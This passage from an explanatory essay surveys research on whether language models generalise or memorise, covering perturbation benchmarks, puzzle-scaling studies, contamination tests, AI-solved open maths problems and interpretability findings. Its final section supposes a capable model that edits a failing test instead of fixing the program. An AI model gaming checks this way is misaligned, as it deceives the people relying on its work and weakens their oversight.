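Reanalysis has weakened the evidence for the smaller drops. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main test on 20 of the 25 models. With only 100 original questions, a model whose true success rate is 80% will often score anywhere between 76% and 84% by chance. The 50 versions of each question are also not independent, because a model that gets one version wrong will tend to get others wrong too. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for both problems, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

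Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges similar. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. Oliver's 44 and 58 kiwis score about 3.4, while 440 and 580 kiwis would score about 5.4. After they allowed for this difference, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. So for several models, the test had partly measured the ability to do arithmetic with larger numbers. They did not retest the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not affect the kiwi result.

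Newer models handle changes of wording better, but unevenly. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested models from that year on the GSM-Symbolic problems, and all of them still lost some accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, in increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models lost little accuracy to rewording and reformatting, but their accuracy collapsed on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to decline to answer.

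Models differ widely in how well they handle changes to harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes of presentation to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as two much smaller open models, Nemotron-7B (53%) and Qwen3-30B (47%). Claude's strong score on the original problems did not reveal this weakness. All five models learned by predicting text, so GPT-5.4's small loss suggests that such training can produce methods that survive a change of presentation. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models also lose accuracy on altered olympiad problems, with changes that include typing errors, irrelevant facts and a move to a different subject.

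### The puzzles that became too long

In June 2025 another Apple team, with several of the same members, made problems harder instead of merely different. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one
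- checker jumping, where red and blue pieces in a row swap sides
- river crossing, where pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there
- blocks world, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

They ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without long written reasoning. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored close to zero on hard ones.

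The models' working also got longer as the puzzles got larger, then got shorter just before accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the method for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

Each extra disc in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves needed. To move a stack of n discs, the player must first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. One wrong move makes the whole answer wrong.

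| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of no error if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so they could not have listed the moves for 13 discs or more. Some cut their lists short with a remark such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A worse mistake was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not solving river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

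Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. This shows the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they can generalise, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

The token limit also can't explain most of the collapse. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, and eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens. A steady rate of slips can't explain it either. Claude 3.7 was nearly perfect with five discs. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, the same accuracy per move would give it about 66% with eight discs, but at that size almost none of the solutions in its working were correct. Something about its approach changed as the puzzle grew. Lawsen thinks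 the models misjudged how many tokens they had left and stopped early. This would fit the shrinking amount of working, but the models would still have failed to finish a task that was within reach.

A repeat of the experiment traced some of the failures to the models and others to the test. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long, and the models still had trouble at around eight discs. But when tested only on river puzzles that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The repeat does not explain why, in the original study, Claude 3.7 could make 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi yet failed a solvable river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such river puzzles are rarer on the web. If so,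 the model's success depended more on familiarity than on length, much as it did with base 9.

### How much of a score is memory?

The titles of two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that developers often use to compare their models with human experts. They used six models, including GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and two DeepSeek models.

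They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% did. They estimated that contamination raised accuracy by about four percentage points, but this is a rough guess because they calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

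In the next test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions so that each described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3 dropped from 83.3% to 68.8%, while GPT-4o's own score barely moved. The average drop in law and ethics was 19.8 points, but with about 16 questions per subject, that amounts to roughly three questions per model. The rewritten questions also added a step, since a model first had to work out what each description referred to, and GPT-4o may have spoiled some questions in rewriting them.

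In their last experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid part of each question and asked the models to restore it. They reported signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions, but this figure, the most alarming in the paper, is probably also the least reliable. When the hidden part was a word in the question, they compared the results with a random draw from the whole vocabulary, but anyone who knows the subject can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Models also reproduced a hidden wrong answer word for word 14.2% of the time, which is harder to explain without memorisation, although some wrong answers are predictable from the others. DeepSeek-R1 never restored anything exactly and scored 29% on the original questions, where blind guessing gives 25%. Reddy and Karmakar attributed this to an unusual kind of memory, but a fault in how they read its answers seems more likely.

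The study refutes the idea that an MMLU score can be interpreted like a person's result on an unseen exam. It can't refute the claim that models generalise, because even on the indirect questions the models scored more than twice what guessing would give.

### Languages nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to refute what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that everything a model writes can be explained by which symbols tend to occur near which others. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples, and chose rules for which familiar word patterns would usually lead to the wrong output. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without written-out reasoning, OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 without post-training.

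One task was to write a story in a language built from letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might produce such pairs just because the prompt lists them, so as a control, Zimmerman and colleagues showed the models the same list and asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs when it was told to use the language and 0.2% in the control. Four of the five set-ups showed a clear difference of this kind; the exception was Llama.

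In another task, models had to add a second, irrelevant verb with the ending -qw beside each main verb. When the instructions added that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs less similar to the main verb.

The translation tasks were the hardest. In one, the ending -qw marked the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, which marked the past with -jx. A model that copied the endings across would get the tenses wrong. It had to combine about 15 such rules. A still harder version used mainly digits and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On this version, Qwen3 with reasoning typically came fairly close to the right answer (a similarity of 0.65, where 1 is identical), but GPT-4o scored only 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen3 occasionally matched the answer key exactly.

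Those exact matches are stronger evidence than the similarity scores. Zimmerman and colleagues compared the models' output with random strings, and on the easier translation task a model could score higher than those just by echoing parts of the prompt. Echoing is much less likely to produce an exact translation under 15 rules. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated passages. They claim only that some models can do this some of the time. This is enough to refute the strong hypothesis, which allows no exceptions. It doesn't affect Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because a model could apply all 15 rules without recovering anyone's communicative intent.

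The two studies are compatible, because a model that has memorised part of an exam may also be able to follow rules it has never seen. Qwen3 models produced the best translations in one study and tied for the largest drop from rewording in the other. GPT-4o's trouble with digits and punctuation resembles GPT-4's trouble with base 9, since performance fell in both cases as the symbols or rules became less familiar.

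### Problems that nobody had solved

A tester who invents a puzzle can never be sure that the training data contained nothing similar. An open mathematical problem is a safer test because there is no answer to copy. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AI systems had, in a few cases, solved problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

One of them concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing shrinks to one fifth of a unit, each such point has 12 neighbours at distance 1, four along the grid lines and eight on slanted lines (because 3² + 4² = 5²), which gives about 6n pairs. Finer grids do better still, but the multiplier grows very slowly. In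 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. For any ε > 0, however small, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Melanie Mitchell in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that the proof joined two parts of mathematics in a way nobody had really tried.

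Contamination can't account for this, because the training text didn't contain a disproof, though it surely contained both areas of mathematics and probably many descriptions of the problem. The model also couldn't have passed just by sounding right, because experts who check a proof will reject it if a step is false.

Strogatz wondered whether a system with knowledge of everything in print might try many connections and occasionally get lucky. Mitchell compared this with a discovery program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the good ones. She said she didn't know how many wrong paths the OpenAI model had followed, or how it determined it was on the right one.

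Later results are hard to explain by luck. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant calculated from a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

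In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 unsolved problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The success rate of about 9% is far above what random combination could achieve, though the model made no reported progress on the other problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

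### Longer tasks

The puzzle experiments suggested that models break down when a task needs many steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this on more practical work, mostly software. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes on half its attempts. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

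Suppose each minute of a person's work is one step, and a single unrepaired mistake ruins the task. A one-hour horizon then corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per step, and a 27-hour horizon to about 0.04%. Real work allows a higher failure rate, since a model that runs its program can find and fix mistakes. Either way, the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues saw at a few hundred moves was not a permanent barrier to long tasks.

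A 50% success rate is a low standard for many uses, though. On the same simple assumptions, a model with a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 27 hours would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes.

### What the sceptics can still say

Melanie Mitchell doubts that "transfer" means much for a system trained on nearly all of written mathematics. Five years earlier she had told Strogatz that AI systems couldn't carry their brilliance into a new domain, citing a program that had to relearn an Atari game if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. She now says a language model may not have to transfer anything because it has already trained on everything. She does call it creative to combine two unexpected ideas into something that works.

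Her point is fair as a warning about measurement, but it isn't enough to defend the popular parrot view. Mathematicians also work from published ideas, and if every new combination of those ideas counts as familiar, so do most mathematical discoveries. A disproof that nobody had written before should therefore count as generalisation.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models produce explanations by association, without inferring anything. On their account, a model proposes candidates but can't test them against reality unless someone connects it to another system, "which only proves the point". They wrote this before the mathematical results of 2026. If a correct new proof can still be described as the product of association, then association can do what they said it only imitates. Their worry about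 checking is better supported, because experts or proof-checking software had to confirm the results before anyone could rely on them, and OpenAI's sign error wasn't caught before publication.

Bender has remarked that when a model's output is true or useful, this is "by chance". If she means that the model has no intention of telling the truth, a model's proof doesn't refute her. But if she means that true outputs are lucky accidents, hundreds of solved problems are strong evidence against her, since a long argument can go wrong in many places. Someone can still call every new proof a remix, but then calling something a remix doesn't imply any limit on what models can do.

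Marcus replied to the picture bet that success on some prompts is not mastery, and the same applies to mathematics. Someone who sees only the problems a model solved learns little about the ones it didn't. Mitchell adds that skill in one field may not carry over to others. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but this led to little in other fields. The comparison is imperfect, because Deep Blue only played chess, while language models prove theorems, write software and translate into invented languages. But mathematics and software are unusual in that a person or a program can check the answer, so developers can reward correct work during training and users can throw away the failures.

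Radiology has less of this advantage. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell says, there is a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems beat doctors on benchmarks. She attributes this to the job being much more open-ended than a series of well-defined tasks. She also describes a system that seemed good at answering questions about scientific diagrams. It could still answer when researchers removed the diagrams, because it could get the answers from the wording of the questions.

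In 2024 Mitchell said that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". Models now do the right thing in some situations that are new to everyone, but the evidence that they do so reliably is much weaker. The same model can solve a competition problem and then get it wrong when the layout changes, and strong models still answer questions that have no answer. A hospital or a law firm can learn very little from a proof of the unit distance result about how often such failures will happen with its own questions, so it would have to test for them itself.

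## What have models been found to compute inside?

Two programs can give the same answers to every question on a test and still work differently. One may follow a rule while the other combines hundreds of shortcuts, and their answers will differ only on questions outside the test. Some researchers therefore study the calculation itself, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. They don't rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer, because that account may be incomplete. Anthropic points out in a post about its research that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

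### Reading a network's state and changing it

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from them, such as whose turn it is in a game. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations carry information about that fact.

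The model may not use that information, though. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a clear case in small language models that had learned noughts and crosses. They showed the models boards that can't occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer tested, but the models still chose ordinary moves.

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information through an intervention, in which they change the model's activations while it is running and see whether its answer changes. They might delete part of the activations, or replace the part that represents one thing with the part that represents another. Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so a good experiment also tries random changes of the same size. Even then, a successful intervention only shows that the model uses the information for the task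 tested, and it might not use it for another.

### A network that adds by rotation

The best-understood example is a tiny network that learned clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 positions. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

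When they took the finished network apart, they found that it gives each candidate answer c a score, approximately

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where a and b are the numbers to add, p is the number of positions on the clock, and the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. (The network also gives each term its own weight.) A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of full turns. That happens for every k when c is the correct remainder.

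Take a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. For c = 2, the bracket is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, so the angle is exactly k full turns and every cosine is 1. The other candidates do worse:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
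| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score 0.62. On a clock with 113 positions, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's score of 1. But different wrong answers score highly for each k, so only the correct answer scores highly for all of them. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

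To calculate these scores, the network first turns a and b into sines and cosines, which places each number on a circle. It then combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which in effect rotates one number by the other. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five key waves reduced performance to chance, while removing nearly everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70%.

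The network first memorised the training sums, during its first 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes it was developing the rotation method, although its answers stayed perfect on the training sums and poor on new ones. Nanda and colleagues could tell because removing the key waves did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums, so it must have been relying less on memory. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised part faded and accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed generalisation "grokking".

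Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks a network's parameters unless they help reduce its errors on the training data, pushed the network towards switching methods. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers, so once it works, weight decay favours dropping the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised. This is a small-scale version of Gwern's argument that training penalises a huge lookup table. It also shows how a behavioural test can mislead. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have seen it fail on new sums and concluded that it had only memorised, when most of the general method was already in place.

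The experiment shows that training can replace memorised answers with a rule, but not that this usually happens in a large language model. This network had a single task and saw almost a third of all possible cases thousands of times. A language model uses the same parameters for a huge range of tasks, and many kinds of problem are rare in its training text. Even on clock arithmetic, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings have produced different circuits. Chance in the starting parameters seems to matter too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the waves by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the parts of a network that happen to start out well placed come to dominate during training.

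### How language models do sums

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar method in a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where a group of neurons in layer 18 adds numbers using several circles at once. A number's position on one circle shows whether it is odd or even, and its positions on the others show its remainder after division by 5, 10 or 100. For example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle of 2, position 2 on the circle of 5, position 7 on the circle of 10 and position 17 on the circle of 100. To add 6 and 8, the model adds separately on each circle, and the results together identify 14.

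Llama uses the same neurons for days and months. When asked which month comes six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. Goodfire, which studies the insides of AI models, tested this by changing the sum on the circles, and the month in Llama's answer changed to match. The researchers had to make the signal many times stronger than it naturally is, so they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". Still, it is hard to describe a model that uses a shared mechanism for sums, weekdays and months as stitching text together.

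Anthropic traced a looser method in its model Claude. According to a press account that the forum user Lojcs reposted, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of partial rules. In an invented example, one rule makes answers between 126 and 135 more likely for sums like 47 + 85, and another makes answers that end in 2 more likely. Neither rule performs addition, but 132 is the only answer that fits both. The paper argues that no single heuristic is likely to work for all results, so on this account the model has no general algorithm for addition.

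These accounts may overlap more than their titles suggest. A circle that repeats every 10 numbers encodes the last digit, and one that repeats every 100 shows roughly where a number lies. Goodfire suspects that the large circles are imprecise and that the small ones help to separate neighbouring numbers, much as Claude's last-digit path corrects its estimate. Researchers could reasonably call this either an addition procedure or a set of heuristics.

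Either way, we can predict some of Claude's mistakes. If its estimate is off by more than five, it should get the last digit right but miss the answer by ten. Longer numbers need a more precise estimate, so errors should become more common. A circle of 10 gives the last digit only in decimal notation. In base 9, the last digit is the remainder after division by 9, which a circle of 10 can't give. If GPT-4 adds in a similar way, that would help explain why it did so badly in base 9. Its method could work for decimal sums it had never seen without being the general method of carrying taught at school.

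### Hidden steps and planned rhymes

Researchers can also look for intermediate steps when a model processes ordinary text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", which often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhymes with "it". They used the copy to guess which concepts led to an answer, then checked the guess by intervening on the original model.

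Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active at an intermediate step. When they replaced those features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that change, but they also found such a link operating alongside the two-step route, so both contributed to the original answer.

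Claude outputs one word at a time, but it can choose a word well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line of verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both features there and strengthened one for "green", the probability of the last word changed. The same intervention had no effect elsewhere in the text.

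Researchers are still uncertain how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which the planned word must also affect the words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, models often pick the rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead by this standard.

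### The board inside Othello-GPT

It is easier to say exactly what a model ought to represent in a board game than in natural language, because the position is always known. In Othello, players take turns to place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on all the moves before it.

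Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data consisted only of lists of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02%.

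Probes could recover the board state from the network's activations. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change the probe's output for one square. If the network used the board state to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against those moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have memorised.

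Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This let them flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a vector to its activations. In the second half of a game, however, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it uses simpler circuits near the end, when most empty squares are legal moves.

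Later research, cited in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that the network may work out the board with many separate heuristics rather than one procedure. One heuristic might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4 and C4 now belong to that player. This is often true, because the move may have trapped them, but when it is false other rules have to correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as working in two steps, first updating the board and then using it to predict moves. The first step can consist of many local rules even if the second depends on the board they produce, so the heuristics don't contradict the interventions.

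A more serious challenge is whether the network can use its board for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave each Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the type behind most language models scored 0.70 if it had first been trained on Othello and 0.71 if it had not. Some other network designs did benefit from the Othello training, but none scored close to 1.

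Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to report the board directly. The reported board often contained mistakes but had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move. Interventions on the network's internal board can therefore work, even though the network learned it only to make that prediction.

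### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test using planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

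Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should do this easily.

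To see what law the model was using, Vafa and colleagues had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five random groups of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search was able to find Newton's law, since it recovered it every time from another model that had been given the true masses, speeds and positions.

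Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't reliably calculate distances, let alone the force.

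Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, in a simpler version of the task, and varied how many of a planet's past positions the network was given. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. A network given a long stretch of orbit can continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Two positions show too little of the curve for that, but they are enough to calculate how gravity will change the planet's motion.

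This evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't prove that either network used what the probes detected. If the account is right, though, a network can predict orbits without Newton's law or memorisation by using Kepler's ellipses, a rule that also works for planets it has never seen. In fact, the networks that saw more of the past predicted orbits more accurately. So good predictions on the training task don't guarantee that a model has found the rule that would help with the next task. An ellipse, for instance, would be little use for predicting the path of a spacecraft after it fired its engine.

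### What changes when training rewards good moves

All the networks above learned by prediction, but developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers. To study what this adds, Nagar and Tan took three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and rewarded them for choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. Before this training, the models found the best move 0.4% to 8% of the time, even with help formatting their answers. Afterwards they found it 27% to 76% of the time.

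The improvement depended on how Nagar and Tan presented the board. When they drew it with text characters instead of describing it in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. The models also handled symmetry poorly. When the board is rotated or reflected, the best move should rotate or reflect with it, but the models chose matching moves only about 57% of the time.

Nagar and Tan used probes to test whether the training had given the models new concepts, scoring each probe from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Probes for simple facts, such as whose turn it was, scored 1 both before and after training, and probes for strategic situations, such as a position where a player must block, scored 0.86 both times. Training had changed which facts stood out most in the activations, but it hadn't made any of the tested concepts easier to detect. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models got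 better at using information already in the prompt and did not acquire higher-order reasoning.

To find where the models choose a move, Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, ran a model on one board in each pair, and replaced part of its activations with those from the other. With the replacement at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The replacement had no effect at the three earlier layers they tried.

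The results support a narrower conclusion than "pattern exploitation". A score of 0.86 is well above guessing, so the models already had some information about strategy, and training may have taught them to use it. They also learned about equally well when Nagar and Tan excluded every rotated and reflected version of a test board from the training data, so they weren't simply copying answers from those versions. The probes covered only the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any reasoning the models did while writing out their working. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this limit and don't claim that their results describe the largest models.

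### Rules, shortcuts and the mistakes they cause

A single model can use both rules and patterns. Claude used both a chain of steps and a shortcut for the same question about Dallas. In the Othello network, a set of local rules apparently built up a board, which the network then used much as a person would. For thousands of passes, the clock network contained both memorised answers and a general method. It is therefore more useful to ask how wide a range of cases a given mechanism covers, and whether the model uses it for the task at hand, than to ask whether the whole model works by rules or patterns.

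On that basis, the popular parrot view is too strong, because Llama's shared addition neurons are good evidence of a general procedure. But the findings support the proto-AGI view less than they might seem to. The Othello network had a usable representation of the board but gained nothing from it on a new task, and another network predicted orbits accurately without learning a usable law of gravity. Most of this evidence also comes from toy networks or from models far smaller than those that solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Those larger models may contain more general mechanisms.

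Different mechanisms should produce different mistakes:

| What the model has learned | Example | Mistakes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | The clock network early in training | Wrong on most new cases, however easy |
| Many partial rules | Addition by heuristics | Near misses, and errors on unusual combinations where the rules conflict |
| A rule that holds under certain conditions | Continuing an ellipse | Very accurate until the conditions change, then wrong in a consistent way |
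| A general rule alongside a shortcut | The capital of the state containing Dallas | Wrong when the two disagree and the shortcut wins |
| A general rule for the whole task | The clock network after training | Few mistakes within the task, but no help outside it |

A sound procedure can also give a wrong answer when one of its inputs is wrong. After Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Claude's reasoning, Claude answered the question about Dallas with "Sacramento", the capital of California. Someone who saw only the question and the answer might conclude that Claude knew nothing about state capitals, even though that part of its reasoning was working correctly.

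## Do capable models fail at random or towards a wrong goal?

A model can have an ability and still fail. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The model may be unable to find the bug, or it may find it on some attempts and miss it on others. It may also program well but edit the test instead, so that the broken program passes.

The right response depends on why the model failed. More training or a better tool can supply a missing ability. If the model succeeds on most attempts, the company can run it several times and compare the results. Neither remedy helps against a model that edits the test, because a more capable and reliable model would only do that more skilfully. The case for safeguards against failures nobody has seen yet therefore depends heavily on how often models use their abilities to pursue an unintended goal.

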